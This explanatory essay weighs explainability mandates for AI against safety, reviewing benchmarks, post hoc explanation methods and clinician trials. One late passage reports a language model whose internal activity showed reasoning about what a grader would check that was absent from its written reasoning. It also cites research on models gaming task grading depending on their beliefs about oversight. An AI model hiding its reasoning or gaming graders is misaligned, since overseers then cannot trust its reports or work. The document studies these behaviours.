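# Should the law ever require a less safe but more explainable AI system?

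## What would such a law require, and what would it cost?

An explainability mandate is a legal rule that forbids or burdens an artificial intelligence (AI) system because people cannot explain its decisions. Legislators, courts and regulators have written or proposed such mandates in fields such as bank lending, medicine and government decisions. They are concerned because engineers now build these systems with machine learning, which derives rules from data instead of relying on a programmer to write them. In a large neural network, those rules consist of millions or billions of numbers that a reader cannot interpret.

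Other laws limit the harm a machine does without regulating how it works inside. The two approaches are usually compatible, but they conflict when a system people can understand injures or kills more people than one they can't. In 2018, a House of Lords committee report, *AI in the UK ready willing and able*, concluded that regulators in some safety-critical fields must be able to require more transparent AI "even at the potential expense of power and accuracy". Experts from the University of Edinburgh had instead recommended to the committee that critical systems be licensed using standardised tests, regardless of how the systems work inside.

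### What counts as an explanation

Sources disagree on what "explainability" and "interpretability" mean. *Managing explanations* (Pérez-Cruz, Prenio and colleagues, 2025), a Bank for International Settlements paper on financial regulation, uses "explainability" for why a model gave an output and "interpretability" for how its inner workings produced it. It notes that the US standards institute NIST reverses these definitions. *Flexible and Context-Specific AI Explainability* (Beaudouin, Bloch and colleagues, 2020) treats the two words as synonyms. The labels matter less to a lawmaker than what a developer has to hand over, which could be an interpretable model, a post hoc explanation or a set of documents.

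An interpretable model is simple or structured enough that a person can follow how it reaches each output. Rudin (2018) gives a complete example in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, which predicts whether someone will be arrested within two years. It predicts an arrest for men aged 18 to 20, for people aged 21 to 23 with two or three prior offences, and for anyone with more than three, and it predicts no arrest for everyone else. An algorithm found these rules in data from Broward County, Florida, where they performed about as well as COMPAS, a commercial risk score used by US courts that draws on more than 130 factors. Few interpretable models are this small, and interpretability is a matter of degree. A decision tree with thousands of branches, for example, is too large for a person to read in practice.

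A system is opaque, or a black box, when people cannot follow its inner workings well enough to say why it gave an output. Rudin attributes opacity to either complexity or secrecy. COMPAS is secret, but judging by its documentation, people could interpret it if its owner published it. A court can order an owner to disclose a secret system, but disclosure does not make a deep neural network understandable.

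Developers of opaque systems therefore turn to post hoc explanations, which a separate method produces after the system has given its output. One widely used method, LIME, alters the input slightly many times, records how the output changes, and fits a simple model to the results. Another, SHAP, divides the credit for a prediction among the inputs. A counterfactual explanation gives the smallest change to the input that would have changed the result. For example, a bank that refused a loan at an income of £30,000 would have granted it at £45,000.

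The weakness of post hoc explanations is that they may not be faithful, meaning they may not match what produced the output. Rudin shows two nearly identical heat maps of the same photograph, one offered as evidence that it depicts a Siberian husky and the other as evidence that it depicts a flute. She also argues that no post hoc explanation can be completely faithful, because one that reproduced the model exactly would make the model unnecessary. *Black Boxes in Black Hole Imaging* (2026) puts the problem in philosophical terms, treating such an explanation as a description of one way the black box might work.

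Doshi-Velez and Kortz (2017) require less of an explanation in *Accountability of AI Under the Law*. They argue that, for most legal purposes, an explanation has to predict how the system would respond to small changes in the case, and that anyone with access can test this by changing an input and running the system again. They suggest that a law could require faithful explanations in a stated share of cases. Their position can be right even if Rudin's is too, because Rudin's argument shows that an explanation must be wrong for some inputs, while Doshi-Velez and Kortz need it to be accurate only for cases close to the one being decided. That may be enough for a loan applicant, but it is much less useful to a regulator who wants to know what a car will do in conditions that nobody has tried. An explainable system is therefore one that is interpretable or whose explanations are faithful enough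 for their purpose.

A developer can help an auditor by disclosing source code, training data, test results and a manual that states the system's purpose and how accurate it should be. But as *AI in the UK ready willing and able* points out, access to the code will not necessarily reveal why a system made a particular decision.

### Who wants one, and for what

Beaudouin and colleagues give the example of a partly automated car that does not slow down for a cyclist. The driver supervising it needs to know immediately that the car has not recognised the cyclist. After a crash, the investigator needs a detailed record of every step, and the manufacturer, as operator of the fleet, needs to know what to fix. A regulator deciding whether to allow the model on the road wants a global explanation of how the system behaves in general. The cyclist, or the cyclist's family, wants a local explanation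 of this particular decision.

Doshi-Velez and Kortz propose that a local explanation should answer at least one of these questions:

- What were the main factors in the decision?
- Would changing a particular factor have changed the outcome?
- Why did two similar cases come out differently, or two different cases the same?

Compensation may not require answering any of these questions. Under US product liability law, they note, a person injured by a badly designed product can recover damages without showing how the maker chose that design.

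Chris Reed, a professor of law at Queen Mary University of London, told the Lords committee that a transparency law must specify whether the decision process has to be explained before anyone uses the AI, or only be discoverable afterwards by testing the system in the same circumstances. Reed thought society could do without the advance explanation where the benefits are large and money can compensate for the losses, but not where fundamental rights are at risk.

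### What "less safe" means

Outcome safety is the rate of harm a system causes in use, such as deaths per billion kilometres. It differs from accuracy on a test. A diagnostic model can score higher than its rival but save no more patients if doctors misread its output. *A moving target in AI-assisted decision-making* (2025) makes the general point that superior accuracy does not guarantee superior outcomes. Doshi-Velez and Kortz discuss evidence about outcomes as an alternative to explanation. An automated landing system might have fewer safety incidents than human pilots, and that record could justify using it even if nobody can explain any single landing. But somebody has to wait for bad outcomes to count them, and the count cannot establish who is to blame for a particular one.

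One system is measurably less safe than another when it causes harm at a higher rate in comparable use (similar roads, weather and traffic), by a margin too large to attribute to chance. The comparison is between two available systems. Even if both are safer than human drivers, a law that requires the less safe one would lead to more deaths than using the other.

Suppose two driving systems each cover 10 billion kilometres a year. One is an opaque end-to-end system, a single large learned model that turns sensor data into driving actions. The other is explainable, so engineers can trace each manoeuvre to its cause. The opaque system kills 3.0 people per billion kilometres, or 30 a year, and the explainable one kills 3.6, or 36 a year. If a mandate replaced the opaque system with the explainable one over the same distance, six more people would die each year at the measured rates.

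These numbers are invented, and the example assumes the rates are known from long records, since 30 and 36 deaths in a single year could easily differ by chance. Researchers disagree about whether explainable systems perform worse. Rudin calls the idea of a necessary trade-off a myth, whereas *When Should AI Decide, Defer, and Deviate?* (2026) measured a 9.1% higher average decision cost for a mostly interpretable system that handles donor kidneys.

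### Four kinds of rule

The strictest rule would ban opaque systems for listed uses, however well they perform. The central bank of the United Arab Emirates comes close to this. Pérez-Cruz and colleagues report that its standards require a bank to treat a supplier's model as unfit for purpose if the bank does not fully understand it. France has a partial ban for government. Its Constitutional Council has ruled that a decision about an individual cannot be based solely on an algorithm that changes its own rules without the control and validation of the body responsible for it.

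A duty to prefer the explainable system is milder, and its effect depends on how much worse that system may be. Rudin suggests that for certain high-stakes decisions nobody should deploy a black box when an interpretable model with the same level of performance exists. This rule would never require a less safe system, because it stops applying once the black box performs better. Looser versions can still apply in that case. *A moving target in AI-assisted decision-making* describes the view that interpretable systems should have priority in high-stakes settings unless there is a clear and compelling justification for the alternative, and *Machine Learning for Medicine Must Be Interpretable, Shareable, Reproducible and Accountable* (2025) argues that they should be the default for clinical decisions. Neither specifies how many extra deaths from using the interpretable system would justify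 an exception.

Pérez-Cruz and colleagues address the same problem through waivers from an explainability standard. A financial regulator could admit a model that falls somewhat short of the standard if its performance is "unambiguously and significantly better", provided the firm tests its stability often and installs circuit breakers to halt it in extreme conditions. Under a similar rule for vehicles, approval of the opaque car would depend on what counts as "significantly" better. Some form of preference rule seems the most realistic prospect. *Epistemic Compression* (2026) predicts that by 2031 regulators such as the US Food and Drug Administration will move toward guidance that favours interpretable designs over post hoc explanation for autonomous high-stakes decisions.

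A law could also require reasons for each decision. In the US, Regulation B requires banks to state the "principal reasons" for refusing a loan, whether or not an algorithm was involved. A bank with an opaque credit model can often comply by using a post hoc explanation method. French law is stricter. When a public body bases a decision on an algorithm alone, it must be able to explain "in detail and in an intelligible form" how the algorithm functioned in the person's case. Beaudouin and colleagues concluded in 2020 that this requirement appears to prohibit convolutional neural networks, a type common in image recognition, unless they come with robust explanation tools.

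The Lords committee similarly wanted to bar the deployment of any AI with a substantial impact on a person's life unless it could fully explain its decisions. According to *To Lead in AI, House of Lords Urges UK to stay nimble*, a commentary by the Canadian law firm McCarthy Tétrault, the UK government answered that too much emphasis on transparency may deter the development of deep learning. But a statute that requires reasons without requiring them to be faithful would be too weak, because a developer could comply with an explanation that is wrong.

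The mildest rule is a duty to document, which does not by itself take any system out of use. In the 2016 *Loomis* case, the Wisconsin Supreme Court let judges keep consulting COMPAS as long as it came with a written warning of its limitations. As a fallback to the tie-breaker, Rudin proposes that anyone who introduces a black box must report how accurate interpretable methods are on the same task. Keeping records takes storage space, and one proposed flight recorder for autonomous vehicles, cited by Beaudouin and colleagues, would have room for only the last three hours of driving.

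Applied to the two driving systems, the rules work out as follows.

| Rule | Opaque car | Extra deaths a year, on measured rates |
|---|---|---|
| Ban on opaque systems | Leaves the road | 6 |
| Preference that tolerates a worse safety record | Leaves the road | 6 |
| Preference only between equals | Stays | 0 |
| Reasons that an opaque system cannot supply | Leaves the road | 6 |
| Reasons that a post hoc method can supply | Stays | 0 |
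| Documents | Stays | 0 |

So a law can require a good deal of explanation without forcing a choice between understanding and safety. That choice arises when the law bans opaque systems, favors explainable ones even if they are somewhat less safe, or imposes a duty to give reasons that in practice rules out opaque systems.

### What the six deaths leave out

Lost performance is one of seven costs that Beaudouin and colleagues list. The others are design work, log storage, exposed trade secrets, conflicts with aims such as privacy and security, slower innovation, and lost flexibility, since giving a reason for one decision creates pressure to apply it to later ones. Lost performance can be the largest of these costs even where errors don't kill anyone. Beaudouin and colleagues cite estimates that criminal transfers amount to 1–2% of world GDP and that the authorities seize less than 1% of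 them. Banks give explainability as one reason for not introducing better systems to detect these transfers.

Two considerations on the benefit side could reverse the result for the cars. The first is the risk of failures that nobody has seen yet, since a measured death rate includes only the kinds of crash that have already happened. Rudin describes a neural network for reading chest X-rays that researchers found was using the word "portable" in the image, which identifies the type of machine, not the condition of the patient's lungs. A model like that can do well until a hospital changes its equipment. If every car in a fleet runs the same model, a similar hidden flaw could make thousands of them fail in the same way, which engineers call a common-cause failure. An explainable design might let someone find the flaw beforehand.

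The other consideration is repair. If engineers can establish why each crash happened and correct the cause, the explainable car's 36 deaths a year could fall. The opaque system will also improve through retraining, so the benefit depends on which system improves faster. If either consideration is large enough, the explainable car would be safer over its lifetime, and the law would not have required a less safe system.

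A claim to reasons is different because meeting it does not reduce the number of deaths. Someone harmed by a machine may be owed an explanation even if it prevents no future harm, much as a citizen is owed reasons for a government decision. Doshi-Velez and Kortz think society may reasonably accept a slightly less accurate loan system in return for being able to verify that it does not discriminate. The loss in their example is financial, but in the case of the cars six more people would die each year, and the claim to reasons would have to be strong enough to outweigh those deaths.

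## Do explainable systems perform worse?

The six extra deaths in the driving example depend on the assumption that the explainable car is more dangerous. Many engineers would expect that. A chart from DARPA, the US military's research agency, shows accuracy falling smoothly as explainability rises, but Rudin, a computer scientist at Duke University, points out that the chart isn't based on data and its axes have no units. She has worked on prediction in medicine, criminal justice, energy and finance, and wrote that she had yet to come across a high-stakes decision that needed a black box. Her argument is good for some kinds of data but much weaker for others.

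### Why a simple model can match a complex one

Rudin's claim is mainly about tabular data, where each column means something on its own, such as age, blood pressure or number of past strokes. Rudin, Chen and colleagues (2021) argue in *Interpretable Machine Learning* that most algorithms predict about equally well from such data. They think that if someone prepares the data first, even logistic regression, which adds up weighted inputs and converts the total into a probability, is often hard to beat.

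Their explanation starts from the statistician Leo Breiman's observation that many different models can fit the same data about equally well. Suppose we accept any model whose error is within a small margin of the lowest that any model achieves. Researchers call these models the Rashomon set, after the film in which witnesses give conflicting accounts of one crime. If the margin is half a percentage point, choosing any model in the set over the most accurate one adds at most half a percentage point of error. The larger the set, the more likely it is to include a model that people can read.

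Noise is one reason many models can be nearly as accurate as the best one. Whether a released prisoner is arrested again depends partly on events that no database records. This limits the accuracy of every model, and a few rules about age and past offences may reach that limit. But if the outcome follows closely from a complicated combination of inputs, few models will come near the best one, and perhaps no simple model will. The argument therefore shows that a good simple model is likely in some conditions, but not guaranteed. Rudin and colleagues also accept that very small models almost always lose some accuracy, so the loss depends greatly on how small a model the law requires.

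Rudin also makes an argument about how people build models, drawing on her work predicting failures in New York City's electricity grid from cable records going back to the 1890s. On a fixed dataset, the algorithms differed by at most 1%. The team gained much more by reading the models, which exposed errors in the data and false assumptions about where the data came from, and its most accurate predictors were simple. This is a good reason to build an interpretable model first, but a weaker reason to forbid an opaque one, since a team could use a simple model to clean up its data and then train a complex model on the result.

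### What happens on tables

Researchers at the business school INSEAD and the University of Antwerp compared interpretable models with less interpretable ones on 90 datasets with yes-or-no outcomes. The interpretable models were decision trees, rule lists and logistic regressions with no more than seven elements, because people struggle to keep more than about seven things in mind. The others were neural networks, random forests (which combine many decision trees), support vector machines with curved boundaries, and versions of the simple models that exceeded the seven-element limit. The researchers trained every model on three quarters of each dataset and used the rest to compare the best interpretable model with the best of the others.

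*Must AI Accuracy Come at the Cost of Comprehensibility?*, an INSEAD Knowledge summary for managers, says companies could have used an explainable model on almost 70% of the datasets "without sacrificing accuracy". In the study itself, however, the best opaque model beat the best interpretable model on 62 of the 90 datasets (68.89%) and matched or lost to it on the other 28 (31%). The summary may be counting small losses as no loss, but it gives no threshold. The two percentages are so close that the summary's claim may simply be the study's finding reversed by mistake.

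The size of the gap is more encouraging for Rudin. It was small on most datasets, though the opaque models did much better on a few and the interpretable model did much better on a few others. Opaque models tended to gain more where a straight boundary could not separate the two outcomes, and less where the data were noisy, which fits the Rashomon argument. Training the interpretable models to imitate the best opaque model also improved them slightly, on average. Both kinds of model were restricted, however. The interpretable models were severely limited by having at most seven elements, and the neural networks had only one hidden layer.

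Hacker et al. (2020) ran a smaller test as part of an article on contract and tort law. They trained seven types of model to recognise spam in 3,733 text messages and tested them on another 1,839. A deep neural network got 98.5% right, a support vector machine 98.3%, logistic regression 97.8%, naive Bayes (which weighs each word separately) 97.7%, a random forest 97.6%, a decision tree 96.5% and a method that looks for similar messages 94.8%. Simple models do well here because single words can be strong evidence of spam. For example, "FREE" in capitals appeared 134 times in spam and once in a genuine message.

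Hacker et al. conclude that simple models can outperform complex ones on a task like this. Naive Bayes did classify about two more messages correctly than the random forest, but the deep network still came first. The network made about 28 mistakes and logistic regression about 40, so the 0.7-point gap between them meant that logistic regression made over 40% more errors.

Opaque models for tables have improved a lot since then. The strongest are now tabular foundation models, which are neural networks trained in advance, often on millions of artificial tables. They can then make predictions for a new table from its labelled rows without further training. The benchmark *TabArena* (2025) tracks them with a measure called improvability. *TabPFN-3* (2026) defines this as the percentage by which the lowest error any method achieved on a dataset is below the model's own error, averaged over all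 datasets. A score of 20% means that the best method for each dataset had, on average, a fifth less error than the model.

A leading interpretable method in the benchmark is the explainable boosting machine (EBM). It learns a separate curve for each input, and a surface for some pairs of inputs, and adds up their contributions, so a reader can see how much being 60 years old adds to a predicted risk. In June 2025 its improvability was 14.4%, against 6.4% for the best opaque model. By October 2026, in the leaderboard that Cheng, Gao and colleagues (2026) published in *TabAbax*, the figures were 20.6% and 3.3%. The gap widened because new opaque models had lowered the best achievable error, not because EBM had become worse. A mandate passed in 2025 would therefore have sacrificed more accuracy by October 2026, even if nobody had amended it. But boosted trees, the opaque models that dominated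 this kind of work for years, scored about 17%, only slightly better than EBM, so a firm that still uses them would lose little accuracy by switching to EBM.

In *Interpretable by Design Tabular Prediction via In-Context Local Linear Learning*, Eisenberg, Berger and Lindenbaum (2026) compared the accuracy of a foundation model, TabICLv2, with that of several interpretable methods, including their new method, TICL³, on four collections of datasets.

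| Collection (datasets) | Opaque foundation model | TICL³ | EBM | Logistic regression |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CC-18 (69) | 87.2% | 85.6% | 84.0% | 76.4% |
| TabArena-Lite (38) | 88.0% | 87.7% | 86.5% | 80.6% |
| TALENT (181) | 83.0% | 81.7% | 77.9% | 73.8% |
| BeyondArena (98) | 83.9% | 83.3% | 82.5% | 78.0% |

Logistic regression trails by 6 to 11 points, EBM by 1.4 to 5.1, and TICL³ by 1.1 on average. The result for logistic regression is hard to reconcile with Rudin and colleagues' claim that it is difficult to beat. However, their claim assumes that somebody has prepared the data with care, and these tests use fixed datasets with standard processing.

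However, TICL³ is only partly transparent. An opaque foundation model picks the training cases most like the new one, and a linear formula adjusted to those cases makes the prediction. Anyone can read the formula's weights, but not why the model chose those cases, and an input with zero weight may still have affected that choice. *Interpretable Tabular Foundation Models via In-Context Kernel Regression* (2026) reports an even smaller loss, at most 0.12 points on 55 datasets, for models that predict by a weighted vote of training cases. In those models too, a neural network determines which cases count as similar. These designs lose little performance partly because they make only the last step readable.

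Even EBM may not be readable enough. Koike (2026), in *BAM*, argues that EBM's curves and surfaces are often too jagged for a practitioner to check against what is known about the subject. Koike's alternative adds up 15 smooth hills and dips, each depending on at most two inputs. On diabetes data it performed almost as well as EBM, ranking a random person with the disease above a random person without it 82.4% of the time, against 83.1% for EBM. In predicting bicycle rentals, its typical error was 66.0 bikes, a third more than EBM's 49.4.

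Averages also hide how much the gap varies between datasets. On one of the seven datasets in *XNNTab* (2025), logistic regression scored 0.701 and boosted trees scored 0.716, on a scale where 1 is perfect. On another, logistic regression scored 0.358 and boosted trees scored 0.974. A neural network designed to be interpretable scored 0.955 on that second dataset, so most of the gap there came from the choice of logistic regression rather than from interpretability itself.

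### Images, language and driving

A photograph, unlike a table of data, consists of pixels whose individual colour values mean nothing by themselves, so even a short rule about them would be unreadable. A system must first turn the pixels into meaningful features, such as whether a cyclist is present, and neural networks do this far better than any hand-written procedure. INSEAD Knowledge accepts that a black box may sometimes be the only feasible option for vehicle vision, diagnosis from images and tools such as ChatGPT. Rudin and colleagues disagree, at least about images. They think interpretable neural networks can be just as accurate, and cite concept bottleneck models as one example.

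A concept bottleneck model has to describe its input in terms that people have chosen before it can give an answer. For photographs of skin, it might work like this:

1. Dermatologists list the features they look for, such as an irregular border, uneven colour and asymmetry, and mark which of them are present in each training photograph.
2. A neural network learns to score each feature from the pixels.
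3. A small, readable model learns to calculate the risk of cancer from those scores alone.
4. In use, a doctor can see the scores, correct one that looks wrong and run the last step again.

A bottleneck model uses a network to score the photograph on a list of features, then a small model to make a prediction from those scores alone. Any information the scores leave out is lost. If cancerous moles also differ in some texture that dermatologists have never named, an ordinary network can use it but the bottleneck model can't. The accuracy gap therefore depends on how complete the list is. It may vanish in a field where experts already know what to look for, and it will be largest where an ordinary network has found something they have missed, which is also where the network could help most.

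Developers can recover some accuracy by training both parts together, but the scores may then carry extra information. A high score for "irregular border" might mean either an irregular border or that unnamed texture, which would make the explanation unfaithful. The bottleneck also doesn't explain step 2, so a doctor can see that the network found an irregular border but not why it did.

The same method could work for a narrow language task, such as sorting complaints by whether they mention an injury or ask for a refund. But it is hard to imagine a list of concepts that would cover everything a general chatbot might have to write. A strict explainability mandate would probably force such a chatbot out of use, because there would be no interpretable version to replace it.

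Driving software can have bottlenecks too. In a modular system, a perception module identifies objects and lanes, a prediction module estimates where each object will go, a planning module chooses a path, and a control module turns the path into steering and braking. The modules exchange messages that an engineer can read, such as one reporting a cyclist 12 metres ahead moving at 18 km/h. After a crash, an investigator can look up whether the car failed to detect the cyclist, wrongly predicted where the cyclist would go or chose a bad path. But the modules themselves are often neural networks, so the investigator may learn which one failed but not why.

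The messages can also leave out something important. Suppose the perception module estimates a 40% chance that a shape at the kerb is a child, but reports only objects with a probability above 50%. The planner receives no report of the shape, so it does not slow the car. An end-to-end system has no such cut-off and can learn from examples to slow down when a scene is ambiguous. Engineers could fix the modular system by passing on every possibility with its probability, but each message would then be longer and harder to follow. Modules also tend to be trained for their own targets, so a perception module that scores well on average may still perform poorly on the few objects that matter most for the next manoeuvre.

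End-to-end training avoids these losses, but the system can learn patterns from its examples that have nothing to do with safety, and nobody can find them by reading messages between modules. Some designs combine the two approaches by having a single large network also report the objects it has detected. Those reports are useful to an investigator only if the network relies on them when it steers.

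The percentages for tabular data can't be applied to cars. A fair comparison would give both systems the same sensors, training data and computing power, and test them on the same roads. Otherwise, the end-to-end car might have a better record only because its maker had more data. Tests on recorded journeys can also mislead if they reward a system for planning the same path as the human driver, because a car that brakes slightly earlier would lose marks without being any less safe. The explainable car's 20% higher death rate in the driving example was invented, and the real gap between two particular cars could be larger, zero or in the other direction.

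### From errors to injuries

Almost all of these results are error counts, but the law would be trading lives for explainability. Suppose a screening programme examines 10,000 people, 500 of whom have cancer. An interpretable model is right about 94% of the 10,000 and an opaque model about 95%, so the opaque model makes about 100 fewer mistakes. Suppose also that one in five patients whose cancer is missed dies as a result, and that false alarms lead to unpleasant further tests but no deaths.

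| Model | Accuracy | Missed cancers | False alarms | Deaths |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Interpretable | 94% | 150 | 450 | 30 |
| Opaque, fewer false alarms | 95% | 150 | 350 | 30 |
| Opaque, fewer missed cancers | 95% | 50 | 450 | 10 |
| Opaque, more missed cancers | 95% | 200 | 300 | 40 |

The same one-point gain in accuracy could save nobody, save 20 people or cause ten more deaths, and a regulator who knew only the two systems' accuracy figures could not tell which. Many benchmarks give only a single score of this kind, and most of their datasets have nothing to do with safety.

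Test scores can also mislead when many of the cases are easy. Rudin and colleagues describe a model used in fertility treatment whose reported score was inflated because the test included many obvious cases. Easy cases can hide the difference between two models as well. If both get the easy 90% of cases right, a one-point gap in overall accuracy is a ten-point gap on the remaining 10%. Most kilometres of driving are easy, so two cars could have nearly identical average scores but very different safety records around children at the kerb.

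### Where the conflict is likely

A mandate would reduce accuracy least where the inputs are already meaningful and the outcome depends partly on luck. Rearrest is the clearest case, since Rudin's three rules predict it about as accurately as COMPAS does. Lending seems similar. INSEAD Knowledge mentions a model of loan default that ordinary customers could understand, with accuracy less than 1% below that of its opaque equivalent. In such fields, there may be no loss of accuracy to weigh against the benefits of an explanation.

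On other tabular data, the loss in performance could be anywhere from negligible to severe, and it is difficult to tell in advance. Billa, Orlandi and colleagues (2026) tested 16 interpretable methods on 216 datasets in *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope*. On classification tasks, no method was reliably better than the others, and a dataset's characteristics did not predict which would do best. A developer who finds that one interpretable method performs poorly has therefore not shown that an opaque system is necessary. A regulator would have to ask for tests of several methods and a count of the dangerous errors each one makes.

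Safety and explainability are most likely to conflict in systems that handle images, open-ended language or driving, because these may depend on patterns that nobody has named. The conflict would be greatest if those patterns helped the system avoid fatal errors in particular. One example would be a self-driving car trained end to end that slows for an unclear shape by the kerb, if its crash record showed that this prevented deaths.

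## Do explanations make people safer?

If a developer can meet a legal duty to give reasons with a post hoc explanation, the duty does not reduce safety, because the safer opaque system stays in use. The duty saves lives only if the explanations are faithful and help somebody make better decisions. Researchers have tested both conditions, mostly in medicine. The results are discouraging for explanations given to a system's users, though explanations may be more useful to engineers looking for faults.

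### How SHAP divides the credit

Many post hoc explanations are feature attributions, which give each input a share of the credit for an output. SHAP calculates these shares with a game theory formula that Lloyd Shapley devised in the early 1950s to divide winnings among cooperating players.

Suppose a hospital model uses age and blood oxygen to estimate a patient's risk of dying. For an 80-year-old with low oxygen, it estimates a 60% risk. To explain this estimate, an analyst picks a reference patient, say a 50-year-old with normal oxygen, whose predicted risk is 10%. Software then runs the model on every combination of the two patients' ages and oxygen levels.

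| Age | Oxygen | Predicted risk |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | Normal | 10% |
| 80 | Normal | 20% |
| 50 | Low | 30% |
| 80 | Low | 60% |

Changing both age and oxygen raises the risk by 50 percentage points, from 10% to 60%, and the method divides those points between them. Changing the age first raises the risk by 10 points, from 10% to 20%. Changing it after the oxygen raises the risk by 30 points, from 30% to 60%. Age gets the average, 20 points. Oxygen adds 20 points if it changes first and 40 if it changes second, so it gets 30. With 20 inputs there would be over a million mixtures, so software often runs only a sample.

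The arithmetic is correct, but the result is easy to misread. Restoring the patient's oxygen would cut the predicted risk from 60% to 20%, as the second row of the table shows. A doctor who sees that low oxygen contributed 30 points might expect the risk to fall only to 30%. Low oxygen raises the predicted risk much more in old people, and averaging over the two orders hides this.

The shares also depend on the choice of reference patient. If the analyst picks an 80-year-old with normal oxygen instead, age gets no credit and oxygen gets 40 points, although the model and the patient haven't changed. A company that wanted to play down its model's reliance on age could choose that reference.

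Some of the mixtures may also describe patients who could not exist, such as one with a toddler's height and an adult's weight. The model's output for such a record means little, but it still counts towards the shares. A dishonest developer could build a system that detects these records and behaves well only on them.

### When a local explanation stops being accurate

LIME's simple model only has to match the opaque one near a particular case. If f is the opaque model and g a candidate simple model, LIME chooses the g that minimises

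Σ π(z) [f(z) − g(z)]² + Ω(g)

Here each z is an altered version of the case, π(z) gives more weight to versions closer to the original, and Ω(g) is a penalty for complexity. The sum measures how much the two models disagree on cases close to the original. In *The Algorithmic Explainability "Bait and Switch"*, Babic and Cohen (2023) point out that there is no purely mathematical way to choose how to measure closeness or complexity. Two competent analysts could therefore produce different explanations of the same decision.

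Babic, a statistician and philosopher, and Cohen, a law professor, illustrate the problem with an imaginary law school that selects students by college grades and scores on the LSAT, the US law school admission test. They invented data for 150 applicants. A straight dividing line, whose formula anyone can read, misclassified nine of them. A small neural network drew a curved boundary and misclassified six.

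They then fitted a straight line to the network's curve to explain its decisions. The line and the curve almost coincide near the average applicant. But an applicant with an excellent LSAT score of 175 would conclude from the line that she needed a grade average of about 3.0, when she actually needed at least 3.4, so she could reapply with a 3.2 and fail again.

LIME would normally fit a new line for this applicant. Babic and Cohen think that makes matters worse, since two applicants may then receive contradictory explanations. Their criticism seems too harsh, because a curve's slope varies and each line can be accurate near its own case. But applicants can't tell from the line how far from their own case it stays accurate.

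### Tests of faithfulness

Researchers can test a feature attribution without fully understanding the model. They can remove the inputs with the largest shares and check that this changes the output more than removing other inputs does. They can plant a known cause, such as a small mark added to every X-ray of a sick patient before training, and see whether the explanation identifies it. Or they can scramble the numbers a network has learned, which should change the explanation completely. Some early methods for drawing heat maps on photographs failed this last test because they produced much the same map for the scrambled network. Their maps reflected the outlines in the photograph more than the workings of the model.

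Another approach compares explanations with the judgement of experts. *A multi-institutional study using artificial intelligence to provide reliable and fair feedback* (2023) did this for a system that rates surgeons from videos and highlights the moments behind each rating. When the system assessed needle handling, its highlights were more reliable for operations on smaller prostates (about 0.54, where 1 is perfect) than on larger ones (about 0.47). An average score would have hidden this difference. Training the system on the experts' own highlights reduced it.

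But an explanation can match what experts would say without being faithful to how the model reached its rating. If a model bases its rating on something silly, a faithful explanation will differ from the experts', and a safety inspector needs to see that difference. Training a system to highlight what experts would highlight could hide the fault without fixing it.

By 2026 much of the research had moved to large language models, which often write out their reasoning before they answer. This written reasoning can be incomplete, even though it looks like an ideal explanation. *claude mythos preview hides its reasoning*, a blog post by akulakov, describes a case from the safety report that the AI company Anthropic published in April 2026 on its model Claude Mythos Preview. Anthropic used tools that translate a network's internal activity into words. The tools produced text about what an automatic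 grader would probably check, none of which appeared in the model's written reasoning.

That is an advance because it gives engineers something besides the model's own words to check an explanation against. But the translation is also a kind of post hoc explanation, so someone has to test whether it is faithful.

Researchers can also learn a lot by experimenting on a model's behaviour. *Why do models task game* investigated why several recent models exploit the way a task is graded. It found that whether DeepSeek v4 Pro does this depends on its beliefs about oversight, how capable the grader is and whether partial success earns points. A developer who knows which beliefs matter can make a limited forecast that the behaviour will become more or less common when those beliefs change.

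In both cases, however, the researchers knew what sort of misbehaviour they were looking for. Predicting a new kind of failure is much harder, because an engineer would have to recognise the internal pattern behind a mistake nobody has seen, and then work out which real situations would trigger it. Researchers who study the inner workings of large models cannot yet give regulators a reliable list of the conditions in which a model will fail. If a law required such a list today, the result would probably be unreliable.

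### Doctors with biased advice

Even a faithful explanation prevents harm only if it changes what someone does. Regulators have recommended explanations partly so that doctors can catch an AI system's mistakes, and a randomised trial published in the medical journal *JAMA* in 2023 tested whether explanations help them do so. In the trial, 457 hospital doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants in 13 US states read descriptions of patients with acute respiratory failure, including chest X-rays, and judged how likely each patient was to have pneumonia, heart failure or chronic lung disease.

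Each clinician saw two cases without AI, then three with predictions from a standard model and three with predictions from one that the researchers had deliberately biased. About half the clinicians also saw heat maps of the parts of the X-ray that had influenced the prediction. Without AI, the clinicians' diagnoses were 73.0% accurate. The table shows how much the AI raised or lowered that accuracy, in percentage points.

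| AI model | Without explanations | With explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | +2.9 | +4.4 |
| Biased | −11.3 | −9.1 |

Clinicians lost 11.3 points with the biased model, far more than they gained with the standard one. The researchers estimated that the heat maps recovered 2.3 points of that loss, with a 95% confidence interval running from 2.7 points worse to 7.2 points better. The heat maps may therefore have helped somewhat, but even the top of that range falls well short of the full loss.

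The heat maps were clear enough to reveal the bias. The University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations* reports that the maps highlighted irrelevant features, such as low bone density in patients over 80. Perhaps the clinicians didn't recognise what they were looking at, because a heat map shows where a model found something, but not what it found or why that affected the diagnosis.

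These estimates may favor heat maps more than the headline result suggests. Taken at face value, they imply that AI without explanations makes clinicians worse overall once more than about one case in five gets biased advice, and that explanations raise this threshold to about one in three. But the calculation depends on small gains from the explanations that may be due to chance, and it comes from written cases rather than real patients.

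### Trust and accuracy

Other experiments also find that most of the improvement in accuracy comes from the AI's prediction rather than its explanation. *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?*, a review of the research, describes a study of 35 neurosurgeons who read 25 brain scans. They were right 82.5% of the time on their own, 87.7% with an AI prediction and 88.5% with a prediction and a heat map. The 0.8-point gain from adding the heat map was too small to distinguish from chance.

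The review rated only eight of its studies (15.7%) as having a low risk of bias, and some of those measured people's opinions. In one, researchers randomly assigned 118 people, none of them medical experts, to three types of explanation. The group that saw counterfactual explanations scored higher on understanding, trust and satisfaction than the other two. In another, 97 clinicians rated a kind of heat map highly for clarity and trustworthiness. A regulator can't infer from either result that patients would be safer, since people may trust an explanation for bad reasons.

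A trial can show whether explanations lead people to follow wrong advice only if it includes some wrong advice. *Explainable AI decision support improves accuracy during telehealth strep throat screening* is weak evidence for a mandate because participants saw only cases in which the AI's advice was correct, a limitation the researchers acknowledge. In such a trial, anything that makes people follow the AI more often will improve their accuracy, even an explanation with no useful content. A safety benefit would require people to follow good advice more often without also following more bad advice.

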